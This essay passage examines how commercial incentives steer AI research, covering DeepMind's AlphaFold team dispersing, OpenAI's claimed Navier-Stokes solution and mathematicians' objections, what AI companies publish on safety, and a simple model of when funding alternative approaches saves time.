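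Most of AlphaFold's original authors had moved to other projects over the previous year, and nearly a quarter of the full-time ones had left DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Some joined projects based on Gemini, Google's language model. Others went to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, Google's sister company for drug discovery. Jumper joined a group trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, then left for Anthropic.

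Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, told the Financial Times that the lab's strategy of pursuing "grand challenges" had "evolved". The Decoder took this to mean that DeepMind was abandoning the approach. According to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, Kohli replied to the report that his group had widened its work without changing direction and was still studying proteins, genomes and enzymes.

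The AlphaFold team had also largely done what it set out to do. John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold won, called the team's breakup "not surprising" in an interview with Randolph for *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. He said DeepMind had chosen protein structure because it was "a good problem where they could show whether they succeeded or not". Biologists still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them. But outside researchers have reproduced and extended much of AlphaFold, so progress on these problems doesn't depend on DeepMind alone.

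Jumper's move to coding is better evidence of commercial pressure than the break-up of the team. Google needed Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to work on coding because its rivals were ahead, not because protein structure was solved. Even so, AlphaFold is evidence against the idea that companies fund only what they can sell soon, because DeepMind spent years on it and then gave away more than 200 million predictions.

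### Famous problems as benchmarks

Companies' preference for problems with a clear result led to open conflict with mathematicians in September 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids and is one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The solution took thousands of AI agents 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*.

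An opinion piece, Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, puts the compute cost at $15 million to $20 million and reports that OpenAI took up the problem after rumours that Anthropic had solved it. If this is right, OpenAI spent at least fifteen times the prize money and chose the problem more in response to a rival than for its mathematical interest. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations with an Anthropic mathematician, accused OpenAI of copying their approach. OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

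Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, issued a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes their complaint that companies rush out solutions without taking time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. Terence Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. By October he feared that companies were using AI in mathematics mainly to test their models, according to Bumiller's *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*.

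Other mathematicians doubted that their own profession had better priorities. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agreed with the criticism of the companies but thought that mathematicians had not put understanding first either. M. Levent Doğan, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), pointed out that universities have long judged people by how many papers they publish. He wrote that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

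In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objected to the declaration's account of mathematics. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding so that they can solve problems. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and could learn from machine proofs as they do from long human ones.

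The companies' choice of problems does not necessarily slow AI, even if the medallists are right about mathematics. Work on a famous theorem can be useful to an AI developer while being a poor use of mathematicians' attention. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, explains in Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the industry funds work on theorem proving because it hopes this will lead to a more general ability to reason. To train reasoning models, companies also need problems whose answers a program can check.

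Commerce could also narrow academic research without funding any of it, because the companies' tools may change what academics choose to work on. In June 2026, mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI. They feared a rush to problems that suit the new tools at the expense of others, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026).

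### What companies choose within safety research

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) found that, of 519 companies that published AI research between 2010 and 2022, 34.5% published work on the ethical, social or legal effects of AI. The 100 leading companies did less of this work, relative to their other AI research, than the 100 leading universities.

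Individual companies differed widely from the average. IBM, Google and Microsoft published such work at about the same rate as elite universities, and half of the 50 most-cited papers from the subject's three main conferences had an author from industry. But company papers dealt less often with moral questions and environmental harm, and company patents rarely cited any of this research.

These figures end in 2022 and cover only peer-reviewed papers, while AI companies publish much of their safety work on their own websites. They also reveal little about research on keeping powerful AI systems under control. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams reviewed 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). They found little or nothing on three subjects: the risks of many AI systems interacting, systems designed to be safe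 from the start, and experiments on models that researchers deliberately make misbehave. They did not expect companies' incentives to work on these subjects to grow much. Anthropic has since published prominent experiments on misbehaving models, so the forecast was at least partly too pessimistic.

Safety work gets commercial support most easily when it also improves the product. In Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", for example, a model learns from written principles instead of relying only on people's judgements. This can make the model better behaved and save money on collecting those judgements. A study concluding that a company should not sell a product has no such commercial benefit.

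### Whether neglecting alternatives costs time

Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) argue for variety in AI research in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, a paper for the Computing Research Association, an American body for computing researchers. They argue that nobody can predict where the next breakthrough will come from, and that ideas that are hard to make money from get little support from markets. They expect most resources to go to problems that matter to large technology companies, and write that without more attention to fundamental questions, "progress in AI will eventually stall".

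Reinforcement learning is an example of academic research that later became important to industry. The US National Science Foundation supported Andrew Barto's work on it for years, and the method is now essential to reasoning models. Barto and his former student Richard Sutton won the Turing Award in 2025. A few academics also kept neural network research going through the 1980s.

Computing researchers would benefit from the public money that the paper recommends. Part of its diagnosis is also out of date. In early 2025, Taufer and colleagues wrote that AI often failed at simple logical reasoning and that larger models and datasets would not be enough. Companies have since made enormous progress in reasoning without abandoning neural networks or language models.

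Sutton himself supplied the best argument for concentration. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he wrote that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build human understanding into their programs and had repeatedly lost to general methods that used more computing power. This happened to Gowers's group at Cambridge, which tried to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models then succeeded without the group's insights. If more mathematicians and programmers had joined the group's effort, they would have taken longer than language models to reach the same result.

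But Sutton's lesson favours any general method that improves with compute, and he does not think language models are the best one. He expects systems that learn mainly from their own experience to overtake them. His argument therefore supports heavy spending on compute more than it supports spending everything on one approach.

Suppose that today's approach and an alternative would each take ten years of work at the industry's full budget to reach some goal. Suppose also that crowding wastes effort, so a quarter of the budget buys half the speed (λ = 0.5 in the research formula). Nobody finds out whether today's approach can reach the goal until the work on it is complete.

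| How the industry spends its budget | Time if today's approach works | Time if it fails and the alternative works |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on today's approach | 10 years | 20 years |
| One fifth on the alternative | 11.2 years | 16.2 years |

Spending a fifth on the alternative adds 1.2 years if today's approach works. If today's approach fails, the alternative is already half finished, which saves 3.8 years. On average, this saves time if today's approach has more than about a 24% chance of failing.

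Splitting the money saves time only if doubling an approach's funding less than doubles its speed. Otherwise, the split would take 20 years in the bad case too. The benefit also shrinks if researchers can recognise a dead end early. The case for variety is therefore strongest when a popular approach has more money than it can use well, which may be true of AI today.

Investors do fund some alternatives. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to do research without short-term pressure to sell products, and it raised $1 billion within months. Yann LeCun, who has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, left Meta to found a company that develops "world models", which learn to predict how the physical world behaves. Both founders were already famous, and a student with an equally good idea would find it much harder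 to raise the money. Without that money, the student may be unable to run the large experiments that are sometimes needed to tell whether an idea is good.

### To whom the questions matter

The incentive argument is that companies make faster progress because they work on problems that matter, but it is unclear to whom the problems must matter. Customers pay for better coding, and AI companies also want it because it speeds up their own research. Few customers need a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, but AI companies value mathematics for training their models and demonstrating what they can do. In both cases, pursuing the companies' interests also makes AI more capable, so the incentive argument applies well.

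Commercial incentives work less well for problems that matter mainly to people with little money or people in the distant future. 爱范儿 argues that drug design, coding and materials research attract support because they improve models or lead to products, while long-term ecological fieldwork does neither. Drug design is too broad a category, though, because some drugs earn far less than they are worth to patients.

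Antibiotics are an example. Scientists had discovered twenty new classes of them by 1962 but have found only a handful since (Chesterman and Loy, 2026, *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). The field had come to look commercially unviable, and industry had largely given it up. Researchers at MIT revived interest in it in 2020, when they trained a neural network to screen large collections of molecules and found a promising antibiotic unlike the existing ones. Industry had done much to develop the method they used.
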